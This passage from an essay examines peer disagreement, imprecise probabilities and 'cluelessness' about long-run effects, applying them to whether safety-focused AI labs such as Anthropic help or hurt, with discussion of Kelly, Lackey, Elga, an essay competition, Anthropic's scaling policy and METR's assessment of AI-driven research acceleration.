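*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that the conclusion is too strong. Many questions are hard, but it is a much bigger claim that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni's position is slightly milder. In the thread with Tremlett, he said the problem is mostly that nobody has developed a good enough theory, though he thinks the bar for one is very high.

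His conclusion also concerns effects on everyone for all time. A strategist who asks only whether a lab makes catastrophe more likely in the next 20 years faces fewer unknowns, and would need a separate argument to conclude that even those are too many to justify a single probability.

### Whether disagreement supports a range

This argument does not depend on disagreement. DiGiovanni's premises would be just as plausible if every strategist gave the lab 70%, because the strategists could all be unaware of the same things.

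In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosophers Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler propose that peers who disagree adopt a set of probabilities that contains both opinions. One of their reasons is that a compromise should preserve whatever the peers agree is irrelevant, and averaging can fail to do so. Suppose that the strategist who gives the lab an 80% chance of helping also puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60%, while her colleague at 30% puts rain at 40%. Both are sure that the weather has nothing to do with whether the lab helps. If they average all their opinions, including those about combinations such as rain and a helpful lab, they get 55% for the lab overall, but 60% if it rains and 50% if it stays dry, so rain becomes evidence that the lab helps. If they keep both opinions instead, rain doesn't change either one.

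The result is less absurd than it looks, because rain would be slight evidence that the first strategist has good judgement, and so a small reason to trust her about labs. Elkin and Wheeler also require a compromise to stay within the range of the peers' opinions. That seems wrong for Christensen's two doctors, who calculate a dose separately and are 97% and 96% confident in the same answer. Once they compare results, both should be more than 97% confident.

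Christensen's diners are a harder case for the proposal. They disagree sharply about the bill, yet a range of probabilities seems out of place. Each has been right as often as the other, so 50% for each answer is well founded. Disagreement therefore justifies a range only when nothing establishes how much each opinion should count, and strategists have no track record that would establish it.

Even then, the spread of opinions is a poor guide to how wide the range should be. If ninety-nine strategists say 80% and one says 30%, the range is the same as if only one said 80%. Adding one strategist who says 5% widens the range considerably, but adding fifty who say 60% doesn't narrow it.

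Disagreement gives some support to DiGiovanni's third premise. He points out that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, still gave estimates of AI risk that differed by several orders of magnitude after extensive debate. He reasons that they would have ended up closer together if their intuitions could properly account for everything that matters. Their disagreement is a good reason to distrust anyone's intuitions about AI, but it is weaker evidence of unawareness, because people who had thought of all the consequences could still weigh them differently.

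### A research group divided over cluelessness

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that tries to reduce *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In January 2025 its executive director, Jesse Clifton, announced that he was stepping down. Over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that nobody could tell whether work on s-risks lowers or raises expected total suffering. The other researchers on the conceptual team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the board and the rest of the staff had not.

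Two of those staff, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took over the leadership. They wrote that they took the arguments seriously and that the group was probably unaware of many important considerations, but they remained convinced that its mission should continue. Clifton had believed for six years that this work was the most important thing in the world. He kept a part-time role and began leading animal welfare grantmaking at the funder Polaris Ventures. He thought his values were more likely to support animal welfare work, though he wasn't confident that it avoided the problem of cluelessness.

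The people who had studied the question most closely reached a conclusion that was very unwelcome to them, which is some evidence for it. But the conceptual team was a handful of colleagues who worked on the same arguments together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of separate opinions. A team that looks for overlooked considerations may also attract people who find such arguments unusually persuasive.

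At the Center, "nobody can tell" was one of the two sides, which also shows that it isn't a neutral position both sides can accept. Anyone who thinks a single probability is unjustified when informed people are split has to apply the same reasoning to this split, and should then be unsure whether a range is the right response.

### The argument from past reversals

DiGiovanni argues partly from history. People who try to do good on a large scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of an action, so they should expect to discover more. Early warnings about AI risk probably seemed safe to spread, but they may have helped to start the companies that now worry the people who gave them. Persuading people to eat less beef looked good for animals until advocates considered that some would switch to chicken or fish, which takes many more animals to produce the same amount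 of meat. In a passage quoted in the thread with Tremlett, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine altruists in the Middle Ages who cared about the far future. These altruists might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever thinking of the benefits of science.

In the same thread, Ben West objected that the modern examples were known risks that people had weighed wrongly. Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "attention hazard" in 2011, and West remembered hearing at a 2015 conference that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, did net harm for this reason. West had probably first read about the beef problem in a 2007 post. He thought current discussions mostly sounded like more precise versions of those from 2016.

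DiGiovanni replied that people had been only roughly aware of these risks. They knew that drawing attention to AI could backfire, but arguably gave the danger too little weight because they had not seen specifically how it would happen.

This reply keeps the examples relevant but weakens what they show. If weighing a known risk wrongly counts as unawareness, so do most mistakes about the future, and the record may show little more than overconfidence. A strategist can correct for overconfidence by moving her 80% towards 50%, without giving up on numbers. The examples are also all reversals, with no count of the judgements that held up.

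Another participant suggested looking further back, to the alchemists who developed gunpowder while seeking eternal life and could not have imagined modern war. That is a much better example of unawareness. West answered that research on how long historical influences last generally finds weaker effects than such stories suggest.

### Acting on a best guess

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), held in August, gathered replies to DiGiovanni from an essay competition. The competition drew 76 entries, according to Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026). One shortlisted entry, by Michael Dickens, defends acting on your best guess.

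Dickens argues that unawareness affects every decision. People eat sandwiches even though nobody has checked every way a sandwich might be deadly. Forecasting gets harder from dice to geopolitics to the far future, but he sees no point at which it becomes impossible.

DiGiovanni thinks a comparison fails once it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. The sandwich is fine however anyone fills them in, but the verdict on a large-scale effort changes with those choices. So he and Dickens agree that unawareness comes in degrees, but disagree about how much makes a comparison fail.

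They also differ over an example about pausing AI. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter in favour of a pause. Suppose someone with no idea whether a pause would reduce the risk of extinction hears that the number has reached 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks she should arguably still have no idea, whereas Dickens feels he would have learned something. Both can be right if she holds a range of probabilities, because the news can move each end up a little and still leave her without a verdict. Dickens's more basic difficulty is that he can't imagine judging two cases to be neither equal nor unequal in strength.

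His advice may suit a person deciding alone, but it is little help to a divided field. If the strategist who says 80% and her colleague who says 30% both act on their best guesses, one may raise money for the lab while the other campaigns to close it.

### Simulated agents

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a contribution to the August discussion, called it strange that even trying to become less clueless would be no better justified than acting at random. *The Learning Trap* (2026) used simulations to examine a similar idea. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and its code. Dan Pandori, a software engineer, chose this line of criticism from several the model proposed, reproduced the results and entered the essay in the competition.

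In the first simulation, an agent chooses 500 times among ten interventions and a safe option with a value of zero. About half the interventions do harm, and trying one gives a noisy reading of its value. One agent has precise probabilities, while two others share wide ranges of probabilities. When those ranges don't settle which option is best, the cautious agent takes the safe option, and the free agent picks at random among all the options that nothing clearly beats.

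Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned an average of about 661 units and the free agent about 670, which is no real difference. The free agent's list of open options shrank from eleven to one as it learned. The cautious agent earned nothing because it never acted. Its ranges were too wide for any intervention to look clearly better than the safe option, and they stayed that wide because it tried nothing. This result was inevitable for an agent that needed proof of benefit before gathering any evidence.

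The second simulation removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions, with evenly balanced evidence, and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin, and the essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. Real strategists are somewhere between the two simulations, since they can at least see whether rivals copied a lab's safety measures.

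In the third model, an agent can decide whether to explore an unfamiliar activity using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A familiar activity yields 1 unit per step. The unfamiliar one either yields 2 units per step or does 50 units of harm on the first step, after which the agent returns to the familiar one. With *T* steps available and a probability *p* that the unfamiliar activity is good, exploring gains *T* units if it is good and loses 51 if it is not (the 50 units of harm plus the 1 unit the familiar activity would have yielded in that step). Exploring is therefore better when *pT* is greater than 51(1 − *p*).

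| Steps available | Chance of a good outcome needed to justify exploring |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 250 | 17% |
| 500 | 9% |

An agent whose range for *p* runs from 15% to 90% should explore if it has 500 steps, because even 15% is enough.

DiGiovanni replied under the essay that he had never told anyone to default to inaction. He claims that impartial altruism gives no reason to favour any option, including inaction, so the cautious agent does not represent his view. He also pointed out that becoming aware of something new is much easier than becoming aware of everything that could reverse the verdict, whereas one visit in the third model reveals all there is to know.

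His strongest objection is that nobody knows how many steps are available. If the number could be anything from 100 to 500, then at 15% the expected result of exploring ranges from a loss of 28 units to a gain of 32, so the calculation no longer supports a verdict. Pandori answered that the remaining disagreement is empirical, about how clueless people are and how hard it is to become less so.

### What a range can still rule out

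Two of the prizewinning essays used ranges instead of rejecting them. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, complained that under the maximality rule a single probability can block a verdict that holds under all the others. He suggested degrees of preference. When the choice is between an effort and doing nothing, one of his formulas divides the midpoint of the effort's range by half its width. The lab with a range of −40 to +60 scores 10/50, or 0.2, while an effort with a range of −1 to +999 scores almost 1. Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that anyone could say where a real range ends. If no one can, the score is as vague as the range.

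The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even people who hold a range of probabilities can eliminate some options. If opposing the same lab exactly reverses the payoffs of supporting it, opposition has an expected value between −60 and +40. Now suppose a third option always wastes 10 units. Supporting the lab is worse than this at 30%, and opposing it is worse at 80%, so neither beats the third option at every probability. But tossing a coin to decide between supporting and opposing does, because its expected value is always zero. Thornley thinks people can sometimes recognise options that are never the best, like the third one here, and drop them.

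Aldred and Tremlett report that the essays did not significantly change the minds of the judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni. This is only weak evidence against the essays, because all three judges had taken cluelessness seriously for years and one of them had written the argument the competition was about.

Clifton found Thornley's argument interesting but thought that the options it still allows have very little support. He wrote that continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab might be the best option on one probability in a person's range but terrible on another, on which the same person should leave and push for a pause.

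## The view that the arguments should decide, whoever disagrees

Averaging two opinions and keeping a range that contains them both have one thing in common, which is that neither depends on whose opinion the evidence supports. The strategist who gives the lab an 80% chance of helping and her colleague at 30% would end up in the same place whichever of them had reasoned well. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. They prefer some form of the *steadfast view*, on which you may sometimes keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. *More Hope for Conciliationism* notes that the opposing view, that peers should give ground, has drawn largely negative attention since philosophers first proposed it. (Steadfast philosophers can't make much of this, since they doubt that it matters how many people are on each side.)

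### Following the evidence

Kelly (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that when two people share their evidence, what each should believe typically depends on what that evidence supports. This is the *right reasons view*. If the arguments about the lab support 80%, the first strategist can keep her estimate and her colleague should adopt it, but if they support 30%, she should adopt his.

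Kelly mainly disputes the symmetry between peers. The two strategists may be equally clever, well informed and fair-minded before they weigh the evidence, but at least one of them then weighs it badly, and that difference should affect whom to believe. The first strategist doesn't have to think she is the better judge in general. She need only think she judged better in this case, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can win a particular game.

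Her colleague can say the same. Kelly accepts that working out what the evidence supports is often hard and that people often get it wrong. The right reasons view is therefore more useful for judging the two strategists than for advising them, because both will believe they are already following its advice to keep their view if they are right.

Kelly also argues from disagreements that never happen. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, some philosophers think you should take one box and others two. Kelly imagines a world with exactly the same arguments in which everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to favour one box. He thinks a student there should reach the same conclusion as a student here, because having more supporters does not make an argument better. For the same reason, the case for one box would not improve if a tyrant killed everybody who favoured two.

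The tyrant is a convincing example because the killings have nothing to do with the merits of the arguments. The imaginary world is less convincing. If the two sides were equally strong, it would be a remarkable coincidence for a hundred people to examine the arguments separately and all choose the same side. Kelly stipulates that it is a coincidence, but the student doesn't know that, so she has good reason to suspect that she missed whatever convinced everybody else.

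### Counting the opinions as well

Kelly later changed his mind about part of this. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), abridged from a 2010 essay, he describes a mathematician who, working alone, proves a long-standing conjecture and recognises that her proof is sound. She shows it to her colleagues separately, so that they don't influence each other, and they all say it is unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, even though she is right. And if their combined verdicts should lower her confidence, the first should already have lowered it a little. Otherwise she could forget each conversation before the next and end up as certain as she began.

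On Kelly's *total evidence view*, you should base your belief on both the original evidence and what your peers concluded from it. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 80% likely, another thinks it is 20% likely, and the evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly thinks the person at 20% should move up a little but stay below 50%, and the person at 80% should come down much further, though he has no formula for how far.

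His strongest argument concerns peers who agree. Suppose the evidence supports only 30% confidence, but one peer carelessly arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. If only their opinions count, both should move to 80% after they meet, and it would be unreasonable for them to be any less confident. Their two mistakes would then have produced a justified belief. The same reasoning seems to imply that someone who had not yet met any peers would be entitled to her opinion simply because she held it.

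A defender of equal weight can borrow a distinction from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between a reasonable response and a reasonable belief. Jack hears a bump in the night and irrationally decides that there is an intruder in the house, even though he owns three cats and two dogs. When he finds nobody upstairs, he infers that the intruder must be downstairs. That is a reasonable response to finding nobody upstairs, but the resulting belief is still unreasonable. Likewise, averaging your view with a colleague's might be a reasonable response to disagreement without the average being a reasonable belief. Kelly considers a similar reply and objects that two people could then share all their evidence and both settle on 50%, with only one of them being reasonable. That result is odd, but it is less of a problem for equal weight than letting two mistakes justify a belief.

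Under the total evidence view, how much strategists should defer to peers depends on how strong their evidence is. Strong evidence can outweigh a peer's opinion, which explains why you can ignore a friend who calculates a share of the bill as more than the whole bill. Many separate opinions can also outweigh weak evidence. A sound proof is about the strongest evidence possible, but the evidence about a lab consists largely of guesses about what its rivals would have done without it. So even if the strategist at 80% has read that evidence correctly, the view may leave her fairly close to where averaging would, and it doesn't let her ignore her colleague. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls it "extremely implausible" that she could leave her degree of confidence exactly where it was.

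### Being very sure, and knowing your own condition

Lackey (2008), in *A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance*, rejects both the claim that a peer's disagreement always matters and the claim that it never does. On her *justificationist view*, how much it matters depends on how justifiably confident you were and on what you know about your own condition. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, explains the view using several of her examples. In one, you have been eating at a favourite restaurant for 15 years, and a friend insists that it is on a different street from the one you remember. Something is evidently wrong with one of you. You know that you are not exhausted or confused by medication, but you can't be as sure about your friend, so your friend is more likely to be the one with the problem.

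This view fits how people respond to disagreement. They give way over mental arithmetic, where everyone makes mistakes, but not over which street they have had dinner on for 15 years. The view also avoids simple egotism, because Lackey holds, in a later chapter with the same title, that nobody may stand firm merely because a belief is their own.

Besong thinks Lackey's view still permits dogmatism. In one example, Keith sees a man hide a library book under his coat and is sure that it is his student Tom Grabit. He calls out Tom's name and the thief runs. Keith's colleague Terence says that Tom told him he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith had strong reasons to be confident, and he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's, so Lackey's conditions seem to let him stay as sure as before. A defender could answer that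 the news of the twin should make Keith less sure, whether or not Terence disagrees. But in real disputes people usually learn of an objection and a disagreement at the same time, and a rule that lets them stay confident despite the disagreement could easily let them ignore the objection too.

The rule is little help to someone who is 80% confident, since she already accepts a one in five chance of being wrong. Knowing that she slept well doesn't rule out common mistakes about AI labs, such as misjudging how competitors will react.

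A colleague's dissent also has to be surprising before it suggests that something is wrong with the colleague. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone thinks Taylor is as likely as they are to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, but would be 95% sure that Taylor was wrong if Taylor denied it. This makes sense because nobody expects such a denial from someone who knows the science. So many informed strategists think a safety-focused lab does harm that nobody can dismiss them this way.

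### Disputes with many connected parts

Elga defends the equal weight view, but his case of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions, may give strategists their best excuse for ignoring it. Suppose the strategist at 80% expects dangerous AI in 20 years, thinks alignment is manageable and trusts companies more than governments. Her colleague expects it in three years, thinks alignment is extremely hard and trusts governments more. These views affect what each thinks of the lab. For instance, if dangerous AI is 20 years away, rivals have plenty of time to copy the lab's safety measures.

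Elga points out that setting disputed reasoning aside, as the independence principle requires, is sometimes easy and sometimes impossible. You can say what you think of Jennifer Lopez while setting aside what you have read in the tabloids, but not while setting aside your belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on that belief. The strategist's views on timelines, alignment and politics may be almost as hard to set aside. She may know that her colleague is a brilliant mathematician, but their dispute could include whether mathematical talent makes someone a good judge of AI companies.

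Whether this entitles her to be confident depends on how much she sets aside. If she sets aside only their reasoning about the lab, she will expect him to be wrong about it, because she thinks he is wrong about everything connected with it. Elga allows that his opposition could then make her more confident that the lab helps. But her colleague can use his own views on timelines and politics to dismiss her in the same way. If she sets aside the connected questions too, she has no opinion of his judgement. That removes her reason to move towards his 30%, but gives her no new reason to think that 80% was right.

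The connections can even make her position look weaker. Suppose she thinks the lab has a 90% chance of helping if her general outlook is correct, but only 20% if his is. An overall figure of 80% then requires her to be about 86% sure of her outlook, since

0.86 × 90% + 0.14 × 20% ≈ 80%.

If she were only 60% sure of it, her figure for the lab would fall to 62%. So besides saying that they see the world differently, she needs grounds for being 86% sure that she is the one who sees it correctly, when equally careful people have looked at the same world and disagree.

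Kelly goes further than Elga and would let her stop counting her colleague as a peer because of the disputes themselves. He imagines a member of a seminar who seems sensible at the first meeting, but who by the end of the semester has answered many objections with replies that seem weak to you. It may be reasonable to think less of that person's judgement, but the replies may also have been good and you were too committed to notice. Kelly admits that the two cases can feel the same to you, which is worrying in a field where some disputes have lasted for ten years.

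Elga accepts that most of the people you count as peers on a tangled issue will already agree with you. If every camp among the strategists defers only to its own members, each will become more uniform without moving closer to the others. Even so, Elga says that on his view, most people should defer much more than they do.

### Whether weighing the arguments is enough

In an online discussion about long-running disagreements in AI safety, one commenter offered a simpler reason to keep your view. Once you have examined your opponents' arguments and found them unconvincing, their disagreement is "screened off", meaning that it gives you no further reason to change your mind. Weatherson makes a similar complaint about the equal weight view. It requires you to move towards a friend's conclusion even after you have examined the friend's reasons and found them unconvincing, although if you had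 found them good you would already have reached that conclusion.

One fact screens off another if, once you know it, the other tells you nothing more. Kelly's early paper gives the example of an insurance company that charges teenagers more because they tend to drive recklessly. If the company could see directly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, the teenager's age would no longer matter, and charging extra for it would count the same risk twice. In the same way, a colleague's opinion may be useful only as a sign of what the arguments support. In symbols, the claim is that

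P(lab helps | arguments, colleague's opinion) = P(lab helps | arguments).

Kelly supports this by imagining that someone asks the colleague for his reasons. The colleague would cite things like the lab's effect on competition. He would not give his own belief as a further reason, so it seems strange for anyone else to count it as one.

The argument works when you can see for yourself what the other person is reporting. If a friend says it is raining and you step outside and get wet, you no longer need the friend's opinion. The argument fails if your colleague has evidence you lack, such as from years spent inside the lab, or if you may have weighed the arguments badly. Suppose the insurer has judged how recklessly the teenager drives only from a ten-minute test drive. The teenager's age is still informative, because the test may have been misleading.

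A strategist's reading of the arguments is much more like the test drive. Suppose that she starts at even odds and reads the arguments as favouring the lab. Her colleague reads them the opposite way, and he reads such arguments correctly 70% of the time. If they make their mistakes separately, his disagreement affects her like this:

| How often she reads such arguments correctly | Her confidence before he disagrees | Her confidence afterwards |
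|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

His opinion is useless to her only if she never makes a mistake. If she is right 99% of the time, she can mostly ignore it, which is why nobody should worry much when a friend denies something they have checked several times themselves. If she is right 70% of the time, his opinion cancels her own reading entirely. This also answers the objection that giving weight to his opinion counts the same evidence twice. His opinion adds no facts about the lab, but it is evidence of how well she has read the facts she has. Kelly had never thought the objection decisive, and by 2010 he accepted that opinions usually count even when both people have all the evidence.

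The commenter acknowledged that the approach depends on your own reasoning being correct, but considered this an ordinary risk that people should accept. The risk is ordinary, but its size varies, and disagreement among capable people is one of the few signs of how large it is. Even someone who turns out to be right loses something by ignoring that sign. Seminar's magazine essay *Persistent disagreement* discusses two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, he has no reason to re-examine his position, look for more evidence or improve his methods.

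### Insiders and outsiders

The commenter's advice was for people who have worked through the arguments themselves. Outsiders who can't tell who is right may well be less confident than any of these insiders. The commenter saw nothing wrong with that, but didn't think insiders should have to share that uncertainty just because outsiders don't understand the arguments as well.

Kelly makes a similar distinction. He agrees that when opinions are your only evidence, you should give equal weight to those of equally good judges. For example, a donor might know that five informed strategists think the lab helps and five think it hurts, but have never read an argument about it. She can use only their opinions and what she already thought of such companies.

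An insider also has the arguments, so she can reasonably reach a different figure from the donor's. But she knows everything the donor knows, including the five-to-five split, and she should still take that into account after reading the arguments. If each of the ten strategists is at least 80% sure of their own answer, then five of them are confidently wrong, which the donor can see without reading the arguments. All ten believe they have weighed the other side's case and found it weak, so having done this doesn't show an insider that she is among the five who are right. She would need something her opponents lack, such as a record of predicting how rival labs would behave.

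### What a group loses when everyone compromises

Even if strategists should give ground to one another, reporting only their adjusted views would be a bad idea. Kelly, following John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, thinks that a group may gather better evidence over time if its members disagree. He adds that people tend to neglect the case for a view that nobody around them holds. In principle anyone could construct the best case against a lab, but in practice someone who believes that case will usually make it better.

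Compromise can also mislead the group about what its members think. Suppose five strategists study a lab separately, and the first concludes that it has an 80% chance of helping while the other four conclude 30%. They then speak in turn, and each reports the average of their own figure and all the figures they have heard. The first says 80%. The second averages 80% and 30% and says 55%. The third averages 80%, 55% and 30% and also says 55%, and the same method gives 55% for the fourth and fifth. The first speaker's opinion is now part of every figure, so an outsider hears one person at 80% and four at 55%, and concludes that everyone thinks the lab probably helps. But four of the five had concluded that it probably hurts, and the five separate estimates averaged 40%.

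The strategists could avoid this by writing down their figures before anyone spoke. But if they then published only the average, an outsider would see a single figure of 40% for all five and might assume they agreed. The outsider would miss the disagreement, which is evidence that people who study labs often misread them.

A strategist therefore has good reason to give two figures. She can say that she puts the lab at 80% on her own reading of the arguments, and at 55% after allowing for the people who disagree. This is honest as long as she says which is which. It also lets her argue hard for an unpopular reading while still taking the disagreement into account when she acts.

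When she has to act, she should use the 55%, since it takes everything into account. She can suspend judgement about whether the lab helps, but not about whether to accept a job there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which every doctor finds the choice between surgery and continued medication too close to call. The doctor in charge may have no opinion about which is better, but if she keeps thinking about it for days, her patient has in effect gone without surgery. A strategist who turns down the job because she is at 55% has also made a choice. When her colleagues make their own choices, they should combine her 80% with their own readings and leave out her 55%, which already includes their opinions.

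## Safety-focused labs, and whether the opinions are independent

A strategist who combines her colleagues' opinions with her own needs to know whether they formed them independently. If ten colleagues give the same 80% estimate for a lab because one friend persuaded them all, their estimates amount to only one independent opinion. The dispute over Anthropic is a good place to look for this problem because the people in it have often read the same posts, worked for the same employers and taken money from the same few donors.

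### OpenAI as the earlier case

OpenAI started as a nonprofit that promised to build AI for everyone's benefit, and people who feared AI helped it grow. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, gave it $30 million. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-led the OpenAI team that built the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI built them partly for safety research. Amodei's group wanted to train AI systems on people's feedback and needed a model good enough at language to discuss human values.

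According to the journalist Karen Hao, Google's executives then turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, even though Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models. They changed their minds only when OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also held back until then. If Hao is right, a few safety-minded researchers at one lab helped start the current race sooner, perhaps by years.

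This is probably the best evidence that a safety-focused lab can backfire. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because ChatGPT came from OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI after falling out with its executives, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Once Google and the Chinese companies had joined in, the race was well under way, though another competitor could still make it faster.

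### The argument over Anthropic

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky described ways of reducing risk that "you can only do if you're a competitive frontier AI company". Such a company can invent safety measures that rivals adopt because they cost little money and barely reduce performance. He has in mind measures like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. A responsible company can also attract staff who care about safety, so that competitors have to improve to recruit them. And it can tell the world what the most powerful models can do.

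When Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out, Karnofsky said AI progress would slow, because fewer people would be working on it. But even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he would expect "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". Many of the remaining developers don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, and they would happily take the investors and much of the staff. Karnofsky would like AI to move more slowly, but he thinks losing the safety-minded people would do more harm than the small delay would do good.

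In 2025 a critic on the EA Forum argued that Anthropic's founders had "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists", first by building GPT-3 and then by starting a company that competed on capabilities. The critic saw "no groundbreaking safety progress" that could justify the speed-up. The critic also argued that engineers who joined to work on safety could end up improving products, that the company's voluntary policies offered reassurance but nobody could enforce them, and that its campaigns favoured risks with cheap fixes. The critic acknowledged that the post left out the other side and was "not a balanced analysis".

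Both verdicts depend heavily on beliefs about the rest of the world. The critic doubts that anyone can control artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) well enough to stay safe. If no one can, safety research at a lab is worth very little, and almost any speed-up in AI development makes the lab harmful. Karnofsky thinks most developers would race whatever Anthropic did, so a fairly small amount of useful research could make the company beneficial. Someone who holds either belief can reach a verdict without learning much about Anthropic. A participant in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, asked what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone "a bit earlier than OpenAI would".

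Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety work and was one of Anthropic's first investors, replied to the 2025 critique. He thought that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists. His profits pay for safety grants, which he thinks are needed more if AI advances quickly. But he accepted that the criticism is fair if investors should consider what would happen if everyone like them did the same. He also admitted that his shares are hard to turn into cash, so the grants could come too late. He did not see a world in which he had declined to invest "being obviously better". Asked whether the safety work he funded makes up for the extra competition, he agreed that this was an open question and added that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning uncertainty about whether the overall effect is good or bad.

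His point about money is fairly convincing, and the critic conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. But an investor known for worrying about AI also endorses the company by investing. Tallinn acknowledged that such investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, which an ordinary venture capitalist might not have done.

### The pledge to pause

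Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

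Karnofsky had advocated the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic's employees had given that impression, describing the policy as an explicit commitment in almost every conversation the commenter had with them about it.

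Critics see this as confirmation that the policy gave false reassurance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the episode "a matter of trust". Supporters can reply that keeping the pledge while rivals carried on would have made the world less safe. Both sides can be right. The reversal is good evidence that outsiders should not rely on the company's voluntary promises, as critics had predicted. It is weaker evidence that the world would be better off without Anthropic, because that depends on what rivals would have done.

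Supporters also credit the policy with influencing the law. According to GovAI, frameworks of this kind became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The 2025 critic thought Anthropic had pushed toward weaker laws. The company had opposed parts of an earlier California bill that would have let the state enforce safety rules before any harm occurred. The critic called Amodei's 2025 opposition to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "a major contribution", but Amodei also asked that state laws stay "narrowly focused on transparency". Both sides agree that Anthropic has influenced policy, but they disagree about what the laws would look like without it.

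### METR's assessment and Anthropic's threshold

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, they concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

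The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

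Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects two years of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. The private version said that exceeding 2 "seems plausible", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

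Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. On November 10, Anthropic said in a prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on anything it had observed in current ones.

A critic can read all this as a company founded for safety doubling its speed, reaching its own warning line and carrying on. Zinner reports that, now that it has reached that line, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, watch for misconduct by people and AI systems, and test its safeguards harder. The company also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus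 that the company will not slow down alone and that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI.

A supporter can answer that rivals would be doing the same thing with less scrutiny. Outsiders know this much about Anthropic's acceleration because it let METR in, and in September Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company's stated purpose was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Either worry about a race or a wish to protect trade secrets before a share sale would explain the redactions.

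These facts are weak evidence about whether Anthropic helps or hurts, because each is about as likely if it helps as if it hurts. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but settling the dispute would also require knowing how fast and how safely other companies would be building AI if Anthropic did not exist. Stronger evidence would be a rival adopting a safeguard only after Anthropic showed that it was cheap, or bringing a release forward because Anthropic was about to launch something better.

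### Twenty opinions that count as two

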